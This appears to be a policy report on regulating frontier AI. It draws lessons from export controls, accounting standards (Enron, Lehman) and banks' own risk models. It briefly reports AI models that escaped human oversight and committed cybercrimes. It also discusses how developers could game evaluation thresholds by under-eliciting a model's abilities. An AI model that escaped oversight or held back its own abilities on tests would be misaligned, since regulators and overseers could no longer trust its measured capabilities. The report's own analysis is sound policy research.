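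Their closest parallel to AI is the US export control on supercomputers, which aimed to stop other countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the control applied to any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then raised it three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit of this kind could work. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

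AI laws that set a threshold for training computation can cover too many models or too few. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the threshold, and as training methods improve, dangerous models can stay below it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. The House bill would let officials correct the first error without a new law, but not the second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it.

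Test scores can also become outdated, even if the model stays the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points out that a frontier system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and computing power together. Better software could therefore make a model more dangerous after it has passed its tests.

Winter and Bullock advise lawmakers to use fewer proxies, state each rule's purpose in its text, review it regularly and revise it quickly. They concede that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. But quick revision is possible. When Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to get around export controls, the Commerce Department issued new controls that took effect in less than a week, though this was a year after the original ones. Revision is easier if evaluation metrics and thresholds are not in the statute, so the Tony Blair Institute's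 *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends leaving most of them to a well-resourced authority.

### Principles depend on trust

Principles can fail in their own ways. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, identifies seven paradoxes, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. The compliance paradox is that flexibility can make companies behave more alike. A company that doesn't know what the regulator will accept may copy its competitors or choose the most cautious option. If the European Commission accepts one developer's biology test as "state of the art", others may adopt it for that reason alone, and the test would then be much like a fixed metric in Europe, although nobody had examined it for that role.

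Enforcement is also difficult, because companies may ignore a principle that nobody enforces but will demand detailed rules if a regulator punishes them for honest misreadings. The deepest problem is that principles can help build trust between a regulator and companies, but work only if some trust already exists. Black adds that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems, so a lack of trust is not in itself an argument for a pass mark.

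### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with principles for frontier AI, oversee developers closely and quickly build their own expertise. Requirements should become more specific as good practices emerge, and some can be specific from the start. For example, governments already know roughly what information they want developers to report, but not how developers should test for dangerous abilities. Even voluntary technical standards should stay general about testing for now, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities differs between models and the model's developer usually knows it best.

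This regime is demanding. Developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and they would need the power to correct inadequate practices.

In a short summary, Schuett and colleagues say the proposal assumes that frontier AI's risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

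In late 2026 the first assumption largely holds. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups cited incidents that summer involving multiple AI agents, as well as models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Nobody has a reliable way to turn test scores into the probability of a catastrophe, although regulators know more about what to look for, as the EU's list of mandatory risks shows.

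The second assumption still holds for measurement but much less for procedure. Testing methods are still immature, but publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents have become common enough that states require them, with fixed deadlines for the reports.

The third is only partly true. Developers have the best access to their own models, but outside groups such as SecureBio now write important tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites testing agreements that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. And even if developers are best placed to improve safety, they may choose not to. Schuett and colleagues insist on oversight because they assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.

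Of the four further assumptions behind the full proposal, the most important may be that regulators can judge a safety practice more easily than they can specify one. This is plausible, since it is usually easier to spot a bad exam than to write a good one. But a regulator that cannot run its own tests has to depend on the developer's account.

Europe has come closest to adopting the whole package because the Commission has powers of investigation. California's SB 53 lacks the close oversight, and so does the federal accord of September 2026, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation.

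### The case for clear rules on deployment

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. The group wants government to set mandatory standards now, with technical advice from developers, and to provide independent assurance at first, because no private market for it exists yet.

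The group's argument about deployment is partly about legal certainty. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the administration has regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria". Without clear rules, developers may face unpredictable officials rather than gain more freedom. Schuett and colleagues assume that rich companies can cope with regulatory uncertainty, but they accept that rules would be more attractive if legal certainty were a key aim. Developers have good reason to want rules if they cannot predict whether they may sell their main products.

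The group, however, asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment when a developer breaks clear standards or a model poses substantial risks. That does not require a fixed metric, and "substantial risks" is itself a principle. A legislature could combine this procedure with the flexible testing that Schuett and colleagues favour. The two proposals differ more on whether the government, or developers under its supervision, should first decide what counts as adequate.

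Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all follow clear federal rules. But regulators in those industries can apply each rule to far more similar cases, which better justifies the work of writing it. The group published Carson's remark with its blueprint for legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which covers only a handful of developers and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That deadline would force Congress to reconsider the law, but far too late to keep a metric accurate. In the nine years from 1991 to 2000, the US government had to raise its supercomputer limit more than 400-fold.

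## Do companies report more truthfully under accounting rules or accounting principles?

Companies' accounts are more informative on average when they follow principles, but managers with a strong motive to mislead exploit the extra freedom. Under rules, managers are more likely to arrange the company's business to fall on the favorable side of a numerical threshold. The strength of enforcement seems to matter at least as much as the wording of the standard.

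Most of the evidence concerns earnings management, which means using accounting choices or business decisions to make profit look the way managers want. For example, a company with $500 million in unpaid customer bills must estimate how much it will never collect. If it lowers the estimate from 2% to 1%, its reported profit rises by $5 million without any extra cash coming in, and the gain disappears later if the customers fail to pay. Accountants call such entries accruals. Real earnings management changes the business itself, as when a company cuts research or rewrites a contract to improve its accounts. This usually costs the company more than changing an estimate, because it gives up something of value. Some earnings management is fraud, but much of it is legal.

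### Why American standards have so many cut-offs

US accounting standards contain more numerical cut-offs, or "bright lines", than the international standards used in Europe and many other places. *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2016) tested five possible reasons for rule-like standards. The risk of lawsuits and the complexity of the subject had the most consistent support. A company that can point to a specific rule has a defence if shareholders sue, and a detailed rule prevents repeated arguments about a complicated transaction. There was weaker evidence that standards gain rules because they are old, because they cover common transactions or because regulators want to restrain managers.

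The two systems differ in degree. In a 2003 study requested by Congress, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, classified the US standards on derivatives, leases and stock compensation as rules-based. They also found that many international standards were rules-based and that others were too general to apply reliably. Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, suggested that international standards looked more like principles partly because they were newer and had had less time to accumulate rules.

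Kabir's *How has IFRS Evolved?* tracks how rule-based the international accounting standards are, using a score that researchers also apply to American standards. A standard gets one point for each of four features: exceptions, a numerical cut-off, unusual length and an unusual amount of guidance. The average score rose from 1.35 in 2001 to 1.67 in 2022, and the revenue standard's score rose from 1 to 4. Ten new standards were together about three times as long as the ones they replaced. Companies and others affected by the standards had asked for much of the added guidance.

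An important flaw in the score is that it doesn't record whether a standard states a principle. A standard with a clear aim, followed by long guidance and a few exceptions, can score as high as a list of arbitrary limits. Kabir found that even as the scores rose, the international board still set out principles first and turned down many requests for more detail.

### A lease just under the line

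Under the US lease standard in force until 2019, a company had to put a lease on its balance sheet if the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. (Two other tests concerned whether the company would end up owning the asset.)

Suppose a freight company leases $100 million of equipment that should last fifteen years. It will pay $13.42 million at the end of each year for ten years. The lease covers only 67% of the equipment's life, so the first test doesn't apply. For the second, the company converts the future payments into today's money using an interest rate that it often has to estimate. At 8%, the payments are worth just over $90 million, so the company must record the equipment as an asset and the payments as a debt, each of about $90 million. At 8.3%, the payments are worth $88.8 million, and the company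 records neither. It shows only the yearly rent as an expense and mentions the future payments in a note.

If the company also has $100 million of other debt and $100 million of shareholders' equity, its debt is 1.9 times its equity in the first case and equal to it in the second, though it has the same equipment and owes the same payments in both. It could also get below the line by negotiating a slightly shorter lease, a real change to the contract that makes little difference to its business. Nelson cites evidence that managers restructured leases in response to this standard.

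Merger accounting once had a similar cutoff. According to the SEC staff, a company that bought 90% of another in exchange for shares might qualify for one accounting method, but a company that bought 89% could not.

Some standards drop the number and require companies to report the substance of the lease. Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, found that companies did not put materially more leases on their balance sheets when the standard had no numerical test, or when it explicitly required them to apply a principle. They compared retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, over a period in which Australia and the UK switched to international standards. Managers who wanted to keep leases off the balance sheet apparently did so under either approach.

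The newer American and international standards put nearly all leases of more than a year on the balance sheet. A company that lowers its estimate from $90 million to $89 million now reduces its reported debt by $1 million instead of $90 million, so it has much less reason to lower the estimate.

### Enron and the 3% test

Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, did many of its deals through special purpose entities, which are separate businesses created for a particular transaction. US accounting rules let Enron leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled it and kept an investment of at least 3% of the value of its assets at risk. If an entity had $100 million in assets, an outsider's $3 million could therefore keep up to $97 million of debt out of Enron's accounts.

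Enron failed even this test in one of its most damaging deals. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board, describes the deal. In 1997 Enron helped create an entity called Chewco to buy out its partner in a joint venture. Enron could not find an outside investor for the 3%, so it financed the purchase almost entirely with debt, but still left Chewco and the joint venture off its balance sheet. In 2001 Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, concluded that Chewco had never met the requirement and that a second entity had also failed it. Correcting the two errors cut Enron's reported profit for 1999 from $893 million to $645 million and added $685 million to its debt.

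Chewco was a failure of enforcement. The rule was clear, and a proper check of the outside investment could have shown that it fell short. Andersen was also poorly placed to object, because on top of its audit fees it had charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and related deals.

Enron's later deals also showed a weakness in the rule. Enron used four entities called the Raptors to "hedge" its investments, so that a Raptor would pay Enron if an investment lost value. A partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer supplied the outside money needed for the 3% test, but the Raptors would have to pay mainly with Enron's own stock. When the investments and the stock both fell, two Raptors could not pay. By then the Raptors had provided more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings for the second half of 2000.

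An outside stake of 3% was a poor choice of metric because it indicates very little about who bears the remaining risk, and here Enron bore most of it. But the accounting advisers to Powers and colleagues considered the treatment of these hedges improper even under the existing standards, so a more independent auditor might also have stopped them.

### Lehman at the end of the quarter

The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in September 2008, used an accounting rule to lower its reported net leverage, which is roughly the assets it had at risk divided by its own capital. Investors were watching this number, and a lower one made the bank look safer.

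Banks often borrow through "repos", in which they sell securities for cash and agree to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. A repo is in effect a short loan, and the securities normally stay on the borrower's balance sheet. In its "Repo 105" deals, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received and recorded the transfer as a sale. It then used the cash to pay off other debts, so its reported assets and debts both shrank. About a week later, it had to return the cash and take back the securities. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, traces the practice to a US standard known as FAS 140, which allowed some repos to count as sales.

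At the end of May 2008, these deals removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet. The bank reported net leverage of 12.1 and would have reported 13.9 without them. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a change of 0.1 as significant.

Commentators disagree about whether Lehman broke the accounting rule. Institutional Investor's *Anton Valukas* quotes Valukas, the court-appointed examiner, as writing that accounting rules "permitted" Lehman to record sales. Accounting Today's *Lehman's Accounting Sleight of Hand Was Less Than Magical* argues that the bank twisted the standards and should have recorded loans. Lehman's legal basis was thin. It could not find an American law firm to confirm that the deals were true sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law and moved American securities through its London business. Repo 105 also cost more than an ordinary repo with much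 the same securities and lenders, so Lehman had little reason to use it except to change its accounts.

Even if the rule allowed the deals, Lehman's public reports described its repos as loans and did not mention the exception. Its directors, the rating agencies and government regulators did not know about it. The rule gave Lehman an exception to invoke, and weak enforcement of the broader duty to give investors a fair picture let the bank do so for years. This could happen without a regulator setting a pass mark, because investors paid attention to the figure and Lehman knew when it would have to report it.

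### What experiments show

Nelson reviewed dozens of experiments and surveys on how accountants and auditors behave under more and less precise standards. In one survey, 253 audit managers and partners described 515 attempts by clients to manage earnings. The table shows how often the auditors made the client correct its accounts. A "precise" standard here had a numerical limit or specifically allowed or forbade the accounting treatment. A client "structured" a transaction when it changed the deal itself or its timing, rather than an estimate.

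| Type of standard | Client used judgment or an estimate | Client structured the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | 39% corrected (115 of 292) | 33% corrected (7 of 21) |
| Precise | 62% corrected (97 of 156) | 15% corrected (7 of 46) |

An auditor can use a precise standard to reject a doubtful estimate, but a client that has built its deal around the standard's limit can use it against the auditor. Overall, auditors corrected 51% of attempts under precise standards and 39% under imprecise ones, which favours rules. However, clients structured 23% of the attempts under precise standards and only 7% under imprecise ones. The survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it cannot show how many they missed.

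Other studies in Nelson's review show how vague wording can fail. Experienced auditors disagreed about how likely a loss must be to count as "probable", and they were more willing to accept a client's preferred treatment when precedents conflicted. In one experiment, however, tax preparers who faced a stricter standard interpreted the evidence more generously, so their decisions were as aggressive as before. But auditors interpreted a vague standard more conservatively when a client exposed them to a higher risk of being sued. Nelson concludes that regulators should avoid precise limits that offer a safe harbour and vigorously enforce the resulting standards.

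Two later sets of experiments favour principles more clearly. Segovia, Arnold and Sutton (2009), in *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact*, asked 114 experienced auditors how much leeway they would give a client. The auditors were more willing to let the client manage earnings under rules than under principles, even when they faced pressure from the client or the SEC. More experienced auditors resisted client pressure better, and less experienced auditors responded more to SEC pressure.

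Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments in which chief financial officers, who prepare company accounts, classified a lease under a more precise or a less precise standard. They reported less aggressively under the less precise one. A strong audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, also made them less aggressive under the more precise standard, but the researchers found no such effect under the less precise one. Strong oversight may therefore partly compensate for a rule that is easy to game.

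These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that vague standards lead to aggressive reporting, probably in part because the experiments tested different situations. In some of the studies that Nelson reviewed, the precise rule clearly prohibited what the client wanted, so it was bound to help the auditor. A lease experiment instead gives managers a threshold that they may be able to stay under.

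The effect of a precise standard also depends on managers' incentives. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* describes a lease experiment with 135 usable responses, in which some executives could sell their company stock at any time and others had to wait five years. When executives could sell at any time, a precise standard led to higher reported income than a vague one, as in earlier work. When they had to wait, the precise standard led to lower reported income. A regulator that changed only the wording of the standard could therefore get opposite results from companies that pay their managers differently.

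### What companies' accounts show

Experiments use invented cases, so other researchers have looked for the same patterns in real accounts. Folsom, Hribar, Mergenthaler and colleagues (2017), in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, measured how much each American company relied on principles-based standards each year. Companies that relied on them more reported earnings that were more informative, more persistent and more closely related to future cash flows. On average, managers seem to have used their discretion to describe the business better.

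But some companies used this discretion to mislead when investors most needed an honest figure. The study found signs of earnings management under principles when companies were close to bankruptcy, issuing new shares or growing fast, and when earnings were near a prominent target.

*The impact of principles-based vs rules-based accounting standards on reporting quality* (Sundvik, 2019), a study from the Hanken School of Economics in Finland, examined two ways that US companies manage earnings. Companies that relied more on principles managed earnings more through accruals, as in the example of the unpaid bills. Rules were associated with more real earnings management, which means changing business decisions to alter reported earnings and is potentially costlier for the company. However, the companies that relied more on principles also had smaller accruals overall and a lower probability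 of financial misconduct.

*Do principles-based accounting standards matter?* finds a similar result in China. It compares the accounts of 654 companies before and after they moved from detailed national rules to international standards. The companies appear to have replaced costly changes to their business with cheaper accounting adjustments. Their earnings became more informative about future cash flows, but less comparable between companies. The results were weaker for privately owned companies than for state-owned ones.

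If managers switch methods in this way, a study that measures only one method can be badly misleading. A researcher who looked only at accruals might conclude that principles encourage manipulation, while one who looked only at business decisions might conclude that they prevent it.

*Rules-based accounting standards and litigation* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2012) found that rules-based standards were associated with fewer shareholder lawsuits, but not with different outcomes once someone had sued. The study examined 353 class actions from 1996 to 2005, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* (2013). In 189 of them the company had corrected its earlier earnings, so everyone agreed that the accounts had been wrong. Even then, errors under rules-based standards were less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so fewer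 lawsuits are not evidence of more honest accounts. The reason appears to be that a company can more easily present a breach of a complicated rule as an innocent mistake.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

The accounting standards a company falls under depend partly on its business. A company that trades derivatives faces detailed rules because derivatives are complicated, and its profits may be hard to predict for the same reason. Standard setters also tend to write rules where they expect lawsuits. Donelson and colleagues (2016) warn that these links limit any causal claim. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and other visible differences, but they may still attribute to principles a benefit that comes from having a simpler business.

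Researchers also cannot observe the profit a company should have reported. They often predict what its accruals should be and treat any difference from the reported accruals, called "abnormal" accruals, as a sign of manipulation. This method can wrongly flag an honest company that had an unusual year. Counts of misconduct include only the cases that someone discovered, so if authorities find misconduct harder to prove under principles, companies reporting under principles will look more honest than they are.

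Most of this evidence also comes from the United States, where shareholders can bring class actions and the SEC can penalise companies. Principles may work better there than they would in a country with weaker enforcement. The theoretical model in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* implies that a principles-based approach cannot work if penalties are too low. Experiments avoid some of these problems by assigning people to standards at random, but their participants risk no money, job or reputation. As Nelson cautions, such studies show the direction of an effect better than its size.

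### What would carry over to AI

The pressure around a threshold would almost certainly carry over to AI evaluation. A developer whose model scores 62% on a biology test with a limit of 60% is in the same position as a company whose lease is worth slightly more than 90% of the equipment's value. It can lower the measured score, for example by making less effort to draw out the model's knowledge, which resembles changing an estimate. Or it can change the model, which resembles restructuring the lease. Here the two cases can differ, because if new training actually removes dangerous knowledge, the regulator gets what it wanted, whereas Lehman's repos left its underlying risks in place.

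The lease reform suggests that a regulator could reduce this pressure by requiring slightly stronger safeguards for each increase in a model's score, so that a developer gains little by lowering a score from 62% to 59%. Lehman's timing suggests that the regulator should also run some tests at times other than a known release date, because developers can prepare for that date.

The conditions under which managers abused principles are a bad sign for developer-chosen metrics, because a developer preparing a major release may be growing fast, raising money and close to a threshold of its own, all at once. The average benefit that Folsom and colleagues found also matters less to a safety regulator than to an investor. An investor with shares in a hundred companies gains if most of them report more informatively, even if a few mislead, but a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe cares most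 about the few that mislead.

The favourable results for principles also depend on precedent, which AI regulation largely lacks. Accountants applying a principle can draw on decades of decisions about what counts as a sale or a debt. AI evaluators have far fewer precedents for deciding whether a biology test is "state of the art", so two honest evaluators could disagree about the same model for years.

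## What happened when banks measured their own risk, and when supervisors set the test?

Large banks understated their risk once their own estimates helped determine how much capital they needed, even though supervisors had approved the models. Supervisors' own tests had other faults, and the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still passing theirs a few months before the government had to rescue them. International rules still allow banks to use their own models but now limit how much the models can lower a bank's capital requirement.

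### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to pay back, mainly shareholders' money and past profits. If a bank funds €100 of loans with €92 of deposits and €8 of capital, it can lose €8 before its depositors are at risk. Banks usually prefer to have less capital than that, partly because tax rules favour debt and governments insure deposits. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

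The minimum comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose agreements countries write into their own laws. The committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets it at 8% of a bank's "risk-weighted assets", with further buffers on top. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a risk weight and adding up the results. Under the first agreement, Basel I of 1988, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital, whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or a struggling airline.

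Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use internal models instead if their supervisor approved. A bank's most important estimate is the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The bank puts this estimate into a formula set by the Basel Committee. The table below shows the resulting risk weights for a loan to a large company, assuming that the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default. The weights come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to the agreement.

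| Reported chance of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.65% | €2.37 million |
| 0.5% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 1% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 5% | 149.86% | €11.99 million |

A bank that reports a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% needs €1.82 million less capital for this loan, a reduction of about a quarter. Or it could use the same €7.39 million of capital to lend €133 million instead of €100 million. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers. According to *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, cutting the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight by ten percentage points, about as much as cutting it from 1% to 0.75%.

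A supervisor would struggle to catch a false estimate of this size. Suppose a bank has 200 such loans and reports a 0.5% chance of default on each in a given year, when the true figure is 1%. The supervisor would expect one default a year based on the bank's estimate, but would see two on average. Even if 0.5% were correct, two or more borrowers would default in about one year in four, so it could take many years to show that the estimate was too low. By then the bank might have a new model.

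### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked German banks' estimates against what happened to the borrowers. They used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted internal models for these loans, but those 45 accounted for about half of the lending. These banks averaged €133 billion in assets, compared with €1.3 billion for the others.

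The changeover took up to five years because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio separately. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years, and once a portfolio had switched, the bank could not move individual loans back. During the changeover, a bank held some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others that still had a fixed weight. It reported a chance of default for both. The fixed-weight loans make a useful comparison because a lower estimate for them did not reduce the capital the bank had to hold.

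Between 2008 and 2012, the banks reported an average default risk of 1.8% on the loans under internal models, and 2.6% of those loans defaulted. On the fixed-weight loans, they reported an average risk of 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The recession can't explain the difference, because defaults on the internal-model loans exceeded the estimates in all five years, including during the recovery.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. They compared cases where one bank had moved its loan to an internal model and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates under internal models were 22% to 29% lower.

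The banks also charged more for the loans they described as safer. Interest rates averaged 8.8% on the internal-model loans and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that the banks' lending staff knew about the extra risk. The supervisors did not have these rates. The researchers had to work them out from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample, so this evidence is less direct.

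Banks understated risk most on the loans where understating it saved them the most. The table divides the internal-model loans into four equal groups by the risk the bank reported.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, as reported | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
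| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk than other banks did for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans, if the formula had used actual default rates. The safest-looking quarter of the loans accounts for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion.

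When a portfolio switched to an internal model, the estimates for its existing borrowers stayed much the same, so the banks do not seem to have rewritten them. But by 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. Some inputs to an estimate are matters of opinion, such as the quality of a company's management, and a loan officer can leave out bad news without changing the approved model.

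A more innocent explanation is that banks compete for borrowers. The bank with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms, so the loans it makes will tend to be the ones it has misjudged. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they think the interest rates are evidence against it being the full explanation. Supervisors may also have made the models too rigid for banks to correct. But when banks had more freedom, because they could also estimate how much they would lose in a default, they reported lower risk weights and suffered higher losses. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they leave open whether supervisors were naive or too close to the banks.

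After the reform, banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the fixed weights, which were mostly small and could not afford the modelling. The reform was meant to make banking safer, but it helped the largest banks grow at the expense of smaller ones. A similar requirement in AI could favour the developers with the biggest evaluation teams.

The approved internal models were better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, but their estimates of how many would default were too low. An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by checking only whether the developer's tests rank models correctly by danger, and not whether they understate the danger of all of them.

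### Several banks, one borrower

American regulators can compare banks more directly because large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential data on 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013, with risk estimates from fifteen very large banks. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate for the same loan.

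Some banks consistently estimated lower default risk than others. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The same bank also reported lower risk when it had less capital, which makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects a lasting difference between cautious and bold banks. Across whole portfolios, estimated default risk differed by as much as one percentage point between banks with little capital and banks with plenty, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

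The connection with capital was weaker for companies listed on a stock exchange, which publish more information and often have a public credit rating. A bank has less discretion in estimating the risk of a borrower whose accounts are public. Poorly capitalised banks' estimates were lower, and they also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, so they were less informative.

Plosser and Santos compare banks with each other, but that doesn't show which ones were right. If all fifteen had been too optimistic, so would the median. Banks can also disagree honestly. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues find that banks disagree about the same loan partly because their credit models differ, and partly because of their incentives and private information.

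For *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could have moved a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although most banks were within one point. The Committee also found that most of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned.

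A supervisor can run an exercise like this without knowing the right answer. AI regulators could likewise give several approved assessors the same model and compare their conclusions. Large differences would show that at least some assessors were wrong, but assessors who closely agreed could still all be wrong, especially if they used the same benchmark. Assessors who knew they would be compared might also copy each other. Plosser and Santos raise this concern about banks, which may report what they expect other banks to report.

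### The case for letting banks use their own models

Fixed weights have a serious flaw, which is why regulators allowed internal models. Under Basel I, a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan to a company, whether the company's chance of default was 0.1% or 5%. Basel II's formula would require €2.37 million at 0.1% and €11.99 million at 5%. The riskier company pays more interest, so a bank that needs equal capital for both loans has a reason to lend to the riskier one, which raises its real risk without changing its measured risk.

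Detailed official weights could reduce this problem, but to set them a regulator would need to know a great deal about every kind of borrower. Banks already have much of this information because they need it to decide whom to lend to. And a mistake in one bank's model may affect only that bank, whereas a mistake in an official model affects all of them.

Behn and colleagues accept some of this argument. They found that banks with internal models increased their lending most to borrowers they rated as safe, as the reform intended. They do not calculate whether the reform did more good than harm. They also doubt that models built by supervisors would have avoided the problem, since banks would adapt to those too.

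AI regulators face much the same choice. If a law required the same safeguards for every model above some amount of training computation, a developer would have no regulatory reason to make a large model less dangerous. A developer's own tests could distinguish a model that will explain how to grow a virus from one that has never learned how, but they would help only if the developer reported the results honestly.

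### Punishing a bad forecast

Regulators could allow internal models and penalise banks whose forecasts are wrong, as they already do for trading. If a bank's daily trading losses too often exceed the level it expected them to exceed on only one day in a hundred, it needs up to a third more capital and may have to revise its model.

*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) studied 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that these penalties were too weak. Banks that had underestimated their losses more often were less likely to report switching to a model that would require more capital. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, the American banks reported 35% less risk and understated it 50% more often. Sizova also notes that Basel III halves the extra capital banks must hold as a penalty, but finds that better supervision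 can help.

Larger penalties may not solve the problem for rare disasters. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) shows mathematically that a regulator can get honest reports about ordinary losses by penalising a bank whose losses were very unlikely under its own model. But if two models differ only about a crash, the regulator learns which one was right only when the crash comes, and by then a bank that chose the optimistic model may be bankrupt and unable to pay. Colliard's remedies are awkward. The regulator could promise to rescue only the banks that had reported cautiously, require so much capital that even a failing bank could pay the penalty, or reward cautious reports in advance.

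Even very bad forecasts can be honest mistakes, which makes punishment harder to justify. Colliard cites Goldman Sachs, which in August 2007 had several days in a row of losses that its models implied should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. The models were clearly wrong, but the losses alone do not show whether anyone chose them because they were wrong.

AI regulators would have the same difficulty, since a catastrophe may be the first proof that a developer's forecast was wrong. A fine at that point might be far smaller than the damage, or more than the company could pay.

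### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them to investors. In 1992 the US Congress created a regulator for the two companies and told it to design a stress test, a calculation of how much capital they would need to survive ten years of bad conditions. The regulator took until 2001 to finish the rule and began enforcing it in 2002. Few financial rules have come closer to a fully prescribed metric, because the regulator wrote the model, published the equations and calculated the result.

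Both companies were still meeting the requirement in early 2008. In September the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, trace the test's failure to a model that the regulator never updated after the rule took effect and a scenario in which house prices fell too little. Either fault alone would have made the test significantly underestimate mortgage losses.

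The regulator had estimated the model from how older mortgages had performed, and those were made when lenders were generally stricter. By 2006, many borrowers had weak credit histories or had not documented their income, but the model did not use borrowers' credit scores. Two mortgages with the same deposit and similar terms therefore looked about equally safe, even if one borrower was much less likely to repay.

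Publishing the model in full probably made it harder to keep up to date. Because the equations were part of a formal regulation, the regulator would have had to propose any change, invite comments and issue a new rule. Publication also let the companies see exactly which risks the test ignored. Frame and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the companies having exploited this, though, because an honest company could have passed an outdated test just as easily.

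The mortgage test failed within about six years of coming into force, even though the industry's main product was a thirty-year loan. An AI benchmark written into law could fail sooner, and officials might not notice because every developer would still pass it.

### A cruder measure that worked better

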